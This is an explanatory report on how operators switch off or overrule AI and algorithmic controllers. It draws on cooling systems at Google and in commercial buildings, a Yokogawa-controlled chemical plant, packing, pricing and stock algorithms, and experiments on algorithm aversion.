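An operator can leave AI mode at any time. The control system then switches to the on-site rules, which are similar to those most of the industry uses. A typical rule might start another chiller (a machine that cools water) whenever the water stays above 10°C for ten minutes. The operator doesn't have to know the right settings, because the rules supply them.

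The human override needs someone to act at the time. The other mechanisms work while the operator is busy elsewhere, but they depend on constraints that people wrote earlier. As in the chemical reactor, the cloud and on-site checks add less protection if both rely on the same thermometer.

### What Google's savings measure

According to Google's own 2018 figures, the AI improved cooling efficiency by 12% when the company launched direct control, and by about 30% nine months later. The figures compare the power needed per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) with the historical level before AI control. A plant that used 0.6 kilowatts of electricity per ton before would use 0.42 after a 30% improvement. If cooling accounted for a fifth of the site's electricity, the whole site would use 6% less.

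Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as new equipment. They also say that Google gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range.

DeepMind claimed in 2016 that machine learning cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later researchers criticised this claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. The 40% figure for advice was also a maximum, while the 30% figure for direct control was an average, so the two do not show that advice saved more energy.

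### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence because it compares AI with fixed rules in the same buildings over the same months. Reinforcement learning trains software on the results of actions, in this case the energy used. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building controls. The two sites were a plant that chilled water for several buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

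The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not carry over into the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex.

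The AI might save more at an average plant, because the project had tuned the rules before the trials. But its savings might be smaller over a whole summer, because the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI's advantage shrank in hot weather with high demand.

Facility staff helped decide what the AI was allowed to do. It had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results, such as water temperature. The managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. The team also found that the rule-based controller was taking actions that the AI's limits prohibited, and relaxed some of those limits. An operator who can switch off the AI can still deal with a situation that the limits don't cover.

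The rules ran each building by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either the AI team or Trane could also turn the AI off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume AI control, just as restarting a robot after an emergency stop takes a deliberate decision.

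Some of the AI's good decisions could look like mistakes. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, where the water was not allowed to exceed 45°F. The AI set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the main pipe at 45°F. An operator who looked only at the chiller might think the AI was breaking the limit and turn it off. Each day the plant then ran under the rules would lose only that day's energy savings.

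*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's, which partly answers that doubt. But whether the method is called reinforcement learning makes little difference to whether staff can safely turn it off.

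### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) reports energy savings of 14% to 21%, with no violations of safety limits, over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes how the data-centre company Equinix lets AI make small changes to airflow within fixed limits, which frees technicians for other work. Phaidra, which sells AI controllers, describes one for the cooling at Merck's largest manufacturing site, where vaccine production needs steady temperatures. Fixed logic and rotating teams of operators ran that cooling before.

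Much of this evidence comes from companies that build, sell or use the systems. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of such learned controllers in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage.

Most data-centre operators are still unwilling to let AI control their equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% would let a properly trained AI choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025, while 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The question didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the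 answers. They add that companies with experience of specialised systems rarely publish their results, for fear of helping competitors.

*Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists loss of control among the common objections. Letting operators switch back to familiar rules partly addresses that objection, but the survey can't show whether it makes them delegate more to the AI.

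### Yokogawa's AI in a chemical plant

An AI controller from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, sets valves directly at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR during the first trial there and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. In the building trials, by contrast, the AI mostly chose targets, such as a water temperature, that ordinary controllers then tried to reach.

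The AI controls part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. This column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the tower has to stay near a set level to protect the product's quality, while the plant uses as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance. Conventional automatic control could not maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

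Yokogawa and the plant introduced the AI in stages. They trained it on a simulator of the plant, then tested it on past and live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), the live test included asking whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a sponsored report on a talk by an ENEOS manager, describes the next stage, in which operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing in the settings they accepted. Like Google's operators in 2016, they could compare the AI's choices with their own before it controlled anything.

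The AI then ran the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over by hand during that time, and all the column's product met its specifications. Fixed rules limited the AI's settings. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment kept working separately from the AI, and the companies planned in advance how staff should respond if it malfunctioned.

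Operators could stop the AI and return to the conventional control system, but some were reluctant to do so on their own. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls may have been sensible, since the column was stable and a colleague might know why the AI had made an odd move. But an operator who feels obliged to ask first does not have a full veto, especially if no colleague can be reached.

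The AI became a normal part of production after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had kept working through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and had used 40% less steam to keep the liquid at the right level than manual control did. Control Global reports that the AI has run for more than four years without model-related problems. The staff are still refining the model, and if a new version disappoints, they can go back to the current one instead of switching off the AI altogether.

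### What makes switching off safe

The control that takes over from the AI matters more than the off switch. Google's operators return to automatic rules, but in Yokkaichi conventional automation never managed the two valves, so stopping the AI presumably means that staff have to adjust them by hand again. Switching it off is then safe only if a capable operator is available at any hour.

A company also has to test its fallback. The building trials did this almost by accident, because alternating daily between the AI and the rules for three months would return control to the rules about 45 times at each site. A company that runs its AI continuously doesn't get this regular testing. Its rules may refer to a pump that was replaced two years ago, or to a thermometer that has since drifted. Staff should therefore test the switch back to the rules after every significant change to the equipment,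 for long enough to show that the rules can keep the process stable.

Switching off an AI controller is also safer if the process changes slowly. Suppose a cooling system holds 100 cubic metres of water and the servers give off 1 megawatt of heat. If the chillers stopped while the pumps kept running, the water would warm by about 1°C every 7 minutes. If the water could safely warm by 5°C, staff would have about 35 minutes to restore cooling. They would usually have longer, because the chillers normally keep running when the AI is switched off.

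Staff have less time to respond as data centres pack more computing into the same space. If the servers gave off 3 megawatts of heat, staff would have less than 12 minutes. Donnellan and colleagues found that the average power of a typical rack of servers rose from 9 kilowatts to more than 11 in a year, partly because of a few very dense sites. Switching off the AI controller may therefore take too long if a technician has to reach the control room first, even if the software stays the same.

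The handover can also cause trouble. Suppose the AI has been cooling the water to 11°C and the backup rules aim for 7°C. If the target drops all at once, several chillers may start together and strain the power supply. Lowering it by half a degree every five minutes avoids this but takes 40 minutes. Engineers call a handover a "bumpless transfer" when the new controller starts from the current settings and moves gradually to its own.

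If the operator left AI mode because the servers were already overheating, the fallback must respond faster than a gradual change would allow. Smolaks reports that Vigilent, which has used machine learning for cooling since 2008, designs its system to provide full cooling if the AI controls have a problem. The company says its product has never caused an outage. Full cooling wastes electricity, but it is simple and protects the servers. A distillation column has no equally simple safe setting, because its liquid level can be too high or too low.

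The equipment may also limit how quickly the fallback can act. In the building trials, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, to protect them from wear. If the AI switches off a chiller just before an operator leaves AI mode, the backup rules may not be able to restart it right away. Either the rules need a way to bypass that limit in an emergency, or the AI has to keep enough chillers running that the rules can always take over.

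Leaving AI mode is not a substitute for an emergency shutdown. If a pipe at the chemical plant leaked, switching off the AI would change what controls the two valves, but the butadiene would keep escaping. Operators need a separate control for each purpose and need to know which one to use.

### Staff skills when the fallback is rare

Before the AI was introduced, operators in Yokkaichi would have adjusted the valves about 96 times a day, or 35,000 times a year, which is about 7,000 a year for each of the five crews. A crew that has joined since then may have made almost no adjustments. It would also be taking over when the AI was performing poorly, perhaps because of a storm or a faulty sensor, and manual control would be harder than usual.

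Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS has published a test of how well operators can still control the column by hand. Smolaks lists harm to skill acquisition as a common objection to AI in data centres, not as a measured effect. The AI could also improve operators' skills. Staff at the plant told Yokogawa that they learned new methods by watching the AI, which can move both valves at once. Watching probably teaches people what a good result looks like, but it gives them no practice in correcting their own mistakes.

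Staff shortages make the problem worse. ENEOS was interested in AI partly because experienced workers were retiring, and more than half of the data-centre operators that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had difficulty finding qualified candidates. AI can reduce the daily work of skilled staff, but if the fallback is manual, the company still needs some of them, and it may not notice they have gone until someone switches off the AI.

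Automatic backup rules reduce this dependence but don't remove it. Someone still has to recognise when the rules are working badly and know how to correct them. By the time a plant has run in AI mode for several years, the technician who wrote the rules may have left. The company could keep a record of why each rule exists and have a newer employee explain those reasons each time it tests the backup rules.

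Regular practice would reduce the steam saving only slightly. If each of five crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the AI would be off for about 40 of the month's 730 hours. A 40% saving would fall to about 38%, provided the crews did as well as operators did before the AI. Crews could start on a calm day with an experienced operator present and move on to harder conditions later.

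A simulator would let operators practise dangerous or rare situations without risking the product. The plant in Yokkaichi already has one, which Yokogawa built to train the AI. An instructor could freeze a valve or make a thermometer drift, then see whether the operator notices, stops the AI and brings the liquid back to its proper level. The same exercise could show whether operators still phone someone before pressing the button.

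## What happened when people overruled packing, stock and price algorithms

Packers, stock planners and pricing staff overrule an algorithm one decision at a time, rather than switching it off as an operator might with an AI controller. They do this so often that researchers can count the overrides and sometimes measure whether they helped. A wrong box or price rarely injures anyone, so companies can also experiment with overrides in ways that would be reckless with a robot's emergency stop.

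### Packing boxes at Alibaba

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, packers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box, and in what order. The algorithm is designed to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Roughly three quarters of the changes were switches to a larger box, according to Imdahl's *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (2023).

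Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a padded coat may squash into a smaller box than its listed measurements suggest. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly. Twelve oddly shaped items may fit the prescribed box in only one arrangement, and the packer uses a larger box instead of searching for that arrangement. This can be reasonable, because the algorithm takes account of box space but leaves out the time the packer would spend searching.

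Imdahl reports that packing took about 50% longer when packers switched to a larger box. Switching probably caused only part of the extra time, because packers switch on awkward orders, which would take longer in any box.

The researchers changed the algorithm rather than force packers to use the small box. The new version predicts which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for them in advance. For two weeks in August and September 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Sun and colleagues report that the trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

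Fewer switches probably explain only part of the saving. Even if every switch added 50% to the packing time, 5.7 percentage points fewer switches would save only about 2.5%. The rest may have come from packers who would have struggled with the small box and now got a larger one. If so, packers who had followed the old instructions were also losing time, and the switches were a sign of a problem that affected more packages than the ones people changed.

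Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. Alibaba may spend more on boxes, but it saves more through fewer delays. The trial compared two algorithms and let packers overrule both, so it can't show what would have happened if Alibaba had not let them.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

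*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando refused price changes at random, without telling the people who made them. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

Zalando's algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then picks discounts between 0% and 70% that should give the highest profit while meeting a revenue target. Fixed limits, such as a maximum change from one week to the next, prevent drastic decisions based on uncertain forecasts.

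Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's discount with a larger one but can't raise a price. Other managers then approve the changes in batches that can include thousands of products, without considering each price. These changes covered about 7% of daily prices, and the affected products brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

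A category manager may spot a new trend before it appears in the sales data. But managers set the same discount in every country, which can be expensive. Suppose a raincoat sells well at 10% off in Sweden but needs 40% off in Spain. A manager who sets 40% everywhere loses most of the margin in Sweden.

To limit the business risk, the first experiment covered only changes that Zalando expected to do badly. A company forecast ranked each proposed change by the difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, and the researchers kept the lower half, which left 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando applied the managers' changes as usual in one group of products and silently kept the algorithm's prices in the other. The researchers assigned each cluster of similar products to one group, so that shoppers who swapped one dress for another would not distort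 the results.

The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered the whole range of 650,000 products in eight countries. Zalando blocked every human price change in the treatment group, whether or not it looked promising. The table shows the effect of blocking for products that managers wanted to discount.

| Changes that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
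| Second experiment: all approved changes | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The last row is the best evidence that the managers' changes could help. Blocking the changes that the forecast ranked higher cut profit by about a third, which means the managers' discounts earned about 47% more profit on those products than the algorithm's prices would have.

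The 237% gain in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks because it was measured from a small base. With the managers' prices, half of that sample would have made a profit and the other half a loss, and the two partly cancelled out. The comparable group in the second experiment, the lower-ranked half, had a much smaller gain that may have been due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small to show a clear effect.

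In the second experiment, blocking reduced sales across the whole range by 5.5%. Revenue and profit each fell by just under 4%, but those falls could have been due to chance. Managers changed only about 7% of the product-country combinations, which dilutes any effect. The algorithm may also have lowered other prices to compensate for the missing discounts.

Both experiments were short for a fashion business. A coat that stays on the shelf at the higher price may have to sell at a loss in spring, and two weeks of data can't show that. The managers' discounts might therefore look better in a longer trial.

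Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking price changes that the forecast ranks low and keeping the others. They think the best human changes go beyond the algorithm's fixed limits when its own forecast supports a bigger discount. That explanation is plausible but untested. One weakness of the filter is that it relies on the same type of forecast that the manager may have good reason to distrust. If a singer wears an obscure hat on television, a manager may be right to change its price, but the change could get a low rank because the forecast doesn't include the television appearance. The ranking worked on average, but it would be risky to make it impossible to overrule.

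### Ordering stock

Imdahl describes a system in which planners who order stock changed only 3.5% of the software's recommendations, although planners using such systems may have to look at every one. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) point out in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* that people's changes may even worsen the results of a well-tuned system.

One method predicts which recommended orders a planner is likely to improve and carries out the rest automatically, which came to more than 70% of orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the remainder, and only 47% of those changes were improvements, even though the method had selected these orders as the most promising. For every 10,000 recommended orders, planners would review at most 3,000, change about 177 and improve about 83.

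This doesn't make the reviews worthless, since one good change can be worth many useless ones. Imdahl's cost rule, which resembles the review-value formula, can be rearranged to say that an order should go to a planner if the chance q of an improvement satisfies

q > (s + c) / (p + s)

Here p is the value of an improvement, s is the average loss when a review brings no improvement, and c is the cost of the planner's time. In an invented example, an improvement is worth 200, a review without one loses 1 on average because planners sometimes make a bad change, and the planner's time costs 2. The threshold is then 3/201, or about 1.5%. In Imdahl's results, planners improved about 2.8% of the orders they still reviewed, which would be above this threshold.

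*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports that managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little past data or when conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when others pressured them or when their incentives did not match the company's interests. For example, a sales team that wants full shelves may push a planner to raise a forecast even though the team knows nothing new about demand.

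*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, 2022) identifies three situations in which human knowledge can help even if the algorithm has plenty of data. The algorithm may lack knowledge of the market, such as what competitors are doing. It may use the wrong kind of model. Or its data may be contaminated, as when a warehouse records a week of stockouts as a week without demand.

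Managers don't necessarily overrule an algorithm when doing so is most useful. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on store managers' orders, found that they complied least when the algorithm was most precise and were more inclined to comply when it was least precise. The study calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers trust their own judgement on easy decisions and rely on the software for hard ones. The managers also tended to postpone orders that the system recommended, rush to order when it recommended none, and increase the quantities when they did follow it.

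*Human-machine interaction in order decisions* examined about 180,000 orders at a maker of material-handling equipment and found that planners changed recommendations when an item was important. They appear to have spent their limited time on what mattered most to the business, which is sensible, but their changes weren't necessarily correct.

### Why override records can mislead

The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether they help. A high number could mean that the software is bad, that people dislike following it, or both. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that managers have been overriding, disabling or dodging software that moves workers between sections of a warehouse. The software rechecks staffing every few minutes, and Amazon plans stricter enforcement, according to the report. Stricter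 enforcement would stop good overrides as well as bad ones unless Amazon can tell them apart.

Comparing results isn't enough either, because the company can't see the result of the decision that an override replaced. Suppose a model recommends ordering 400 units and the planner orders 200. If only 150 sell, the planner was clearly right to order less. If all 200 sell, nobody knows whether customers would have bought 10 more or 200 more. This makes the planner's successes easier to see than the failures, which look like products that sold well. When the planner raises an order from 200 to 400, the company learns more, because it usually has enough stock to see how much customers wanted.

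*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person supervising a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to act, such as whether to take a tissue sample from a patient. The person also has an opinion about each case, and doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are. They find out who was right only if they act, so their opinion of the machine stays the same when they do nothing.

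An invented example illustrates the consequences. A machine in a factory recommends which pumps to open for inspection, and it may be one of two types. The better type flags 90% of worn pumps and 10% of sound ones, while the worse type flags 80% and 20%. The maintenance crew currently trusts the machine and opens only the pumps it flags. Suppose the machine is the better type and 50 of the plant's 1,000 pumps are worn. The last column gives the factor by which each result should multiply the odds that the machine is the better type.

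| Pump | Machine's advice | Number | Does the crew see the result? | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | Open | 45 | Yes | × 1.125 |
| Sound | Open | 95 | Yes | × 0.5 |
| Sound | Leave closed | 855 | No | × 1.125 |
| Worn | Leave closed | 5 | No | × 0.5 |

The crew sees 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. Each correct warning slightly raises the odds that the machine is the better type (0.9/0.8 = 1.125), but each false alarm halves them (0.1/0.2 = 0.5), so the crew soon concludes that it has the worse type. If the crew opened every pump, it would also see the 855 cases in which the machine was right to leave a pump closed, and the full results would strongly favour the better type.

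Once the crew distrusts the machine, the crew opens the pumps that look suspect to them. They can then check whether the machine's advice was right for each of those pumps, including the ones it would have left closed. Because the machine is better than the crew, it does well in this comparison, so the crew starts to trust it again and the false alarms return. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can go on forever when the machine is better but cases that need action are too rare. In this example, their formula puts the limit at about 40% worn pumps, so most real plants would be below it.

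The crew can also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that it has the better machine when it has the worse one. This can happen when more than about 60% of the pumps are worn, because most of the machine's warnings are then correct and the crew doesn't see the worn pumps the machine misses. With luck the crew may instead reach the right conclusion, but more data of the same kind doesn't guarantee that.

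The model simplifies real life. A worn pump that nobody opens will eventually fail, so some of the missing evidence does arrive, although it comes late and the failure is expensive. People also don't update their opinions by such exact rules. But ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) stresses that the main result doesn't depend on any dislike of machines. A manager who sees an engineer repeatedly overrule a good system may blame stubbornness, when the engineer is responding sensibly to one-sided results.

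De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a person who decides every case on their own judgement but notes what the machine would have done. In their model, this person always eventually learns whether the machine is better. A company can copy this by running new software in the background before its planners have to follow or overrule it. The drawbacks are that the company gets no help from the software in the meantime, and that the check ends when the software goes live.

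Courts have a similar problem when judges overrule software that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for such one-sided data. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Bail is very different from stock ordering, but the judges presumably also believed they had good reasons to overrule the software.

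### Withholding some overrides at random

The most reliable way to find out whether overrides help is to withhold a small share of them at random. When a planner changes an order, the software records both the original recommendation and the change. In, say, one case in ten, it carries out the original recommendation anyway. Because chance alone decides which changes take effect, the two groups of orders should be alike on average, so a difference in later costs or sales shows what the planners' changes were worth.

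Zalando ran its experiments in much this way, except that it withheld changes for whole clusters of products. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a precedent in hiring, where a large company let an algorithm randomly override experienced staff who screened applicants for software engineering jobs.

A test of this kind can take months. Suppose planners see 10,000 recommendations a week and change 3.5% of them, and the company withholds a tenth of those changes. That is 35 withheld changes a week. After half a year, the company could compare 910 withheld changes with 8,190 that took effect. If the standard deviation of order cost is about 300, it could reliably detect an average difference of about 30 per order. To compare changes made for different reasons, it would need to run the test for longer or withhold a larger share.

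The company should never withhold an override at random if someone could get hurt. A supervisor who keeps robots out of an aisle, or an operator who stops a reactor feed, needs to know the command will work every time. So does a planner who blocks a recalled product or an illegal shipment. The test should cover only decisions where any loss would be modest and recoverable, such as a routine order below a certain value.

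Planners should also be able to mark a change as one that must stand. This protects the company when a planner knows of something serious, but the results then apply only to the unmarked changes. If planners mark half of their changes, the company learns little about the half they care about most.

Deciding what to tell the staff is harder. Zalando's managers did not know about the experiments, so they could not adjust their behaviour. Secrecy would be a bad idea in a permanent scheme, because a planner who discovered that the software had ignored some changes might stop trusting the override. The company could announce that the software ignores a few low-value changes at random, without saying which ones. Some planners might then request larger changes than they want, and the company could check for this by comparing requests before and after the announcement.

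### Which overrides to keep, question or learn from

An override should stand without discussion if it concerns safety, or if the person can see a relevant fact that isn't in the software's data and a mistake would cost little. A packer who finds a crushed box should take another one. The time spent explaining the choice would cost more than the box, and at Alibaba's override rate of 5.8%, asking for explanations would interrupt about one package in 17. Companies also have good reason to give planners some freedom with new products, because the model has little past data on them.

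People who make larger changes based on a judgement about demand should have to give a reason code, a short label picked from a list, such as "promotion cancelled", "supplier late", "request from sales" or "forecast looks wrong". They have to pick it when they make the change, before the result is known, since almost anyone can find a good reason for a decision that worked out. The list has to be short, or busy planners will pick whatever comes first.

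Reason codes are particularly useful for changes that follow a known bad pattern, such as raising an order that already includes a safety margin. They let the company sort the results of a random test by reason, though they don't prove that a change was right. If changes marked "promotion cancelled" save money and those marked "request from sales" lose it, the company can let the first kind through and require a second opinion for the other.

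A reason code could also make Zalando's proposed filter less strict. When the forecast ranks a price change low, the software could hold the change until the manager enters a fact that the forecast lacks. The manager with the hat on television could do that in a few seconds. A manager who only felt that the price was too high would have nothing to enter and might reconsider.

If many people make the same change for the same reason, the company should consider changing the algorithm, as with the default on Herrmann's coffee machine. The right fix depends on why people make the change. If packers use smaller boxes because the listed measurements of coats are wrong, someone should correct them. If packers use larger boxes because the prescribed arrangement takes too long to find, the algorithm should account for packing time as well as space.

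A repeated override isn't always a good one, though. An algorithm that learned to copy the store managers who kept increasing their orders would have spread their overordering to every store. The company should compare the old and new versions in a randomised trial before adopting the change, as Alibaba did. This is also easier on the staff than withholding their overrides, because they can still correct whichever version they get.

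Automating more orders makes it harder to learn from people in this way, since planners can't correct an order they never see. A company that automates 70% of its orders could still send planners a small random sample of the automated ones. If planners start improving many of the sampled orders, conditions have probably changed since the company decided those orders no longer needed a person.

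## Whether the power to override makes people delegate more

An override may be worth having even if people rarely improve a decision with it, because it may lead them to automate more. Planners who know they can overrule ordering software may be more willing to use it, and after some months of good results they may let it place more orders by itself.

The argument has four steps, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold:

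1. People who can stop or overrule a system are more willing to try it. For this to matter, they must have a choice about using it, and worry about losing control must be part of what puts them off.
2. Trying the system gives them evidence about it. They have to see how its decisions turn out, including the ones they rejected.
3. The evidence justifies trust. The system has to be good, and people have to change their opinion of it by roughly as much as the evidence warrants.
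4. Trust leads them to delegate more. The new tasks have to resemble the old ones, because a year of good orders for screws is weak evidence about winter coats.

### The Dietvorst experiments

Most of the experimental evidence is about people's willingness to try a system. People often avoid an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be less averse to an algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

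In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. A second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits on changing the model's forecasts.

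| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| First | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

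The groups that could make changes were also more accurate and earned more, because more people in them used the model. Their changes often made its forecasts worse. In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts. The average error in the second round was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 20.3 for those who could change the model's forecasts freely, 17.9 for those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and 18.2 for those who used them unchanged. The last two are too close to tell apart. People chose their own method, so the comparison is imperfect.

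Combining these errors with the shares from the first experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the control improves accuracy. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 22.5. If 76% use the model with small changes, it falls to about 19.5. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, it would be 18.2. The control therefore improves accuracy mainly when people are free to refuse the model. A factory can usually require its staff to use a system, although staff who resent it may find ways around it. In the third experiment, people who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust it.

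### Why a tiny adjustment was enough

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. On average, people with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, rather than a lot of it. They tested only limits between 2 and 10, so a limit of 1 might have put people off.

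A change of 2 percentiles can't correct a large error. If the model places a student at the 50th percentile and the student's actual percentile is the 80th, a person can only raise the forecast to the 52nd. Perhaps people value the change because it makes the forecast feel like theirs. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites evidence that forecasters make small adjustments partly for this reason.

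The effect also holds when the forecasts come from a person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

The finding should worry anyone who relies on a veto for safety. If a plant gave its operators a dial that shifts the AI's temperature setting by half a degree, they might accept the AI much more readily, but the dial couldn't correct a 10-degree error. A company that mainly wants acceptance has a reason to offer the cheapest control that reassures people. Such a control does little harm as long as everyone knows its limits, as the participants in these experiments did. It becomes dangerous if operators check the AI less because they have it, or if managers count it as a safeguard and remove an effective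 one.

The Dietvorst experiments are only indirect evidence about whether an emergency stop makes people more willing to work with a machine, because they let people adjust or replace forecasts, not halt a process. An emergency stop is very different from adjusting a forecast, since people rarely use it but it can prevent a very large loss.

### Replications and contrary results

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. The share who chose to use the model was 51% among people who couldn't change its predictions and 74% among those who could change them by up to 50 bikes.

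Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The share who chose the model was 64% with the charts and 60% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the charts seemed to have. They also note that participants may not have studied the charts. Still, the result suggests that staff will probably accept a system more readily if they can change its output than if they are shown once how it works.

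Cheng, in a study also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that a replication only partly confirmed the effect. Letting people choose the algorithm that trained the model also made them less averse to using it, but letting them choose its input data did not. Control over both the training and the results reduced aversion no more than control over one. A factory might therefore win as much acceptance by involving staff in choosing the software as by letting them correct it later, although the experiment used online participants, not factory staff.

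Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that being able to change the forecasts had a much smaller effect on uptake and reduced accuracy. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a Swiss technical university, did the same maths-test task, but chose between the algorithm's forecasts and those of an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time even when they couldn't change the forecasts. Letting them make changes raised that share by 7 percentage points, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

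The two results on accuracy are compatible. In the Dietvorst experiments, people who refused the model fell back on their own poor forecasts, so anything that made them accept it helped. In the Swiss experiment, everyone received a good forecast whichever source they chose, so only their changes to it could affect accuracy. An override can therefore improve results by persuading people to use a system, even if their changes make the system's output worse.

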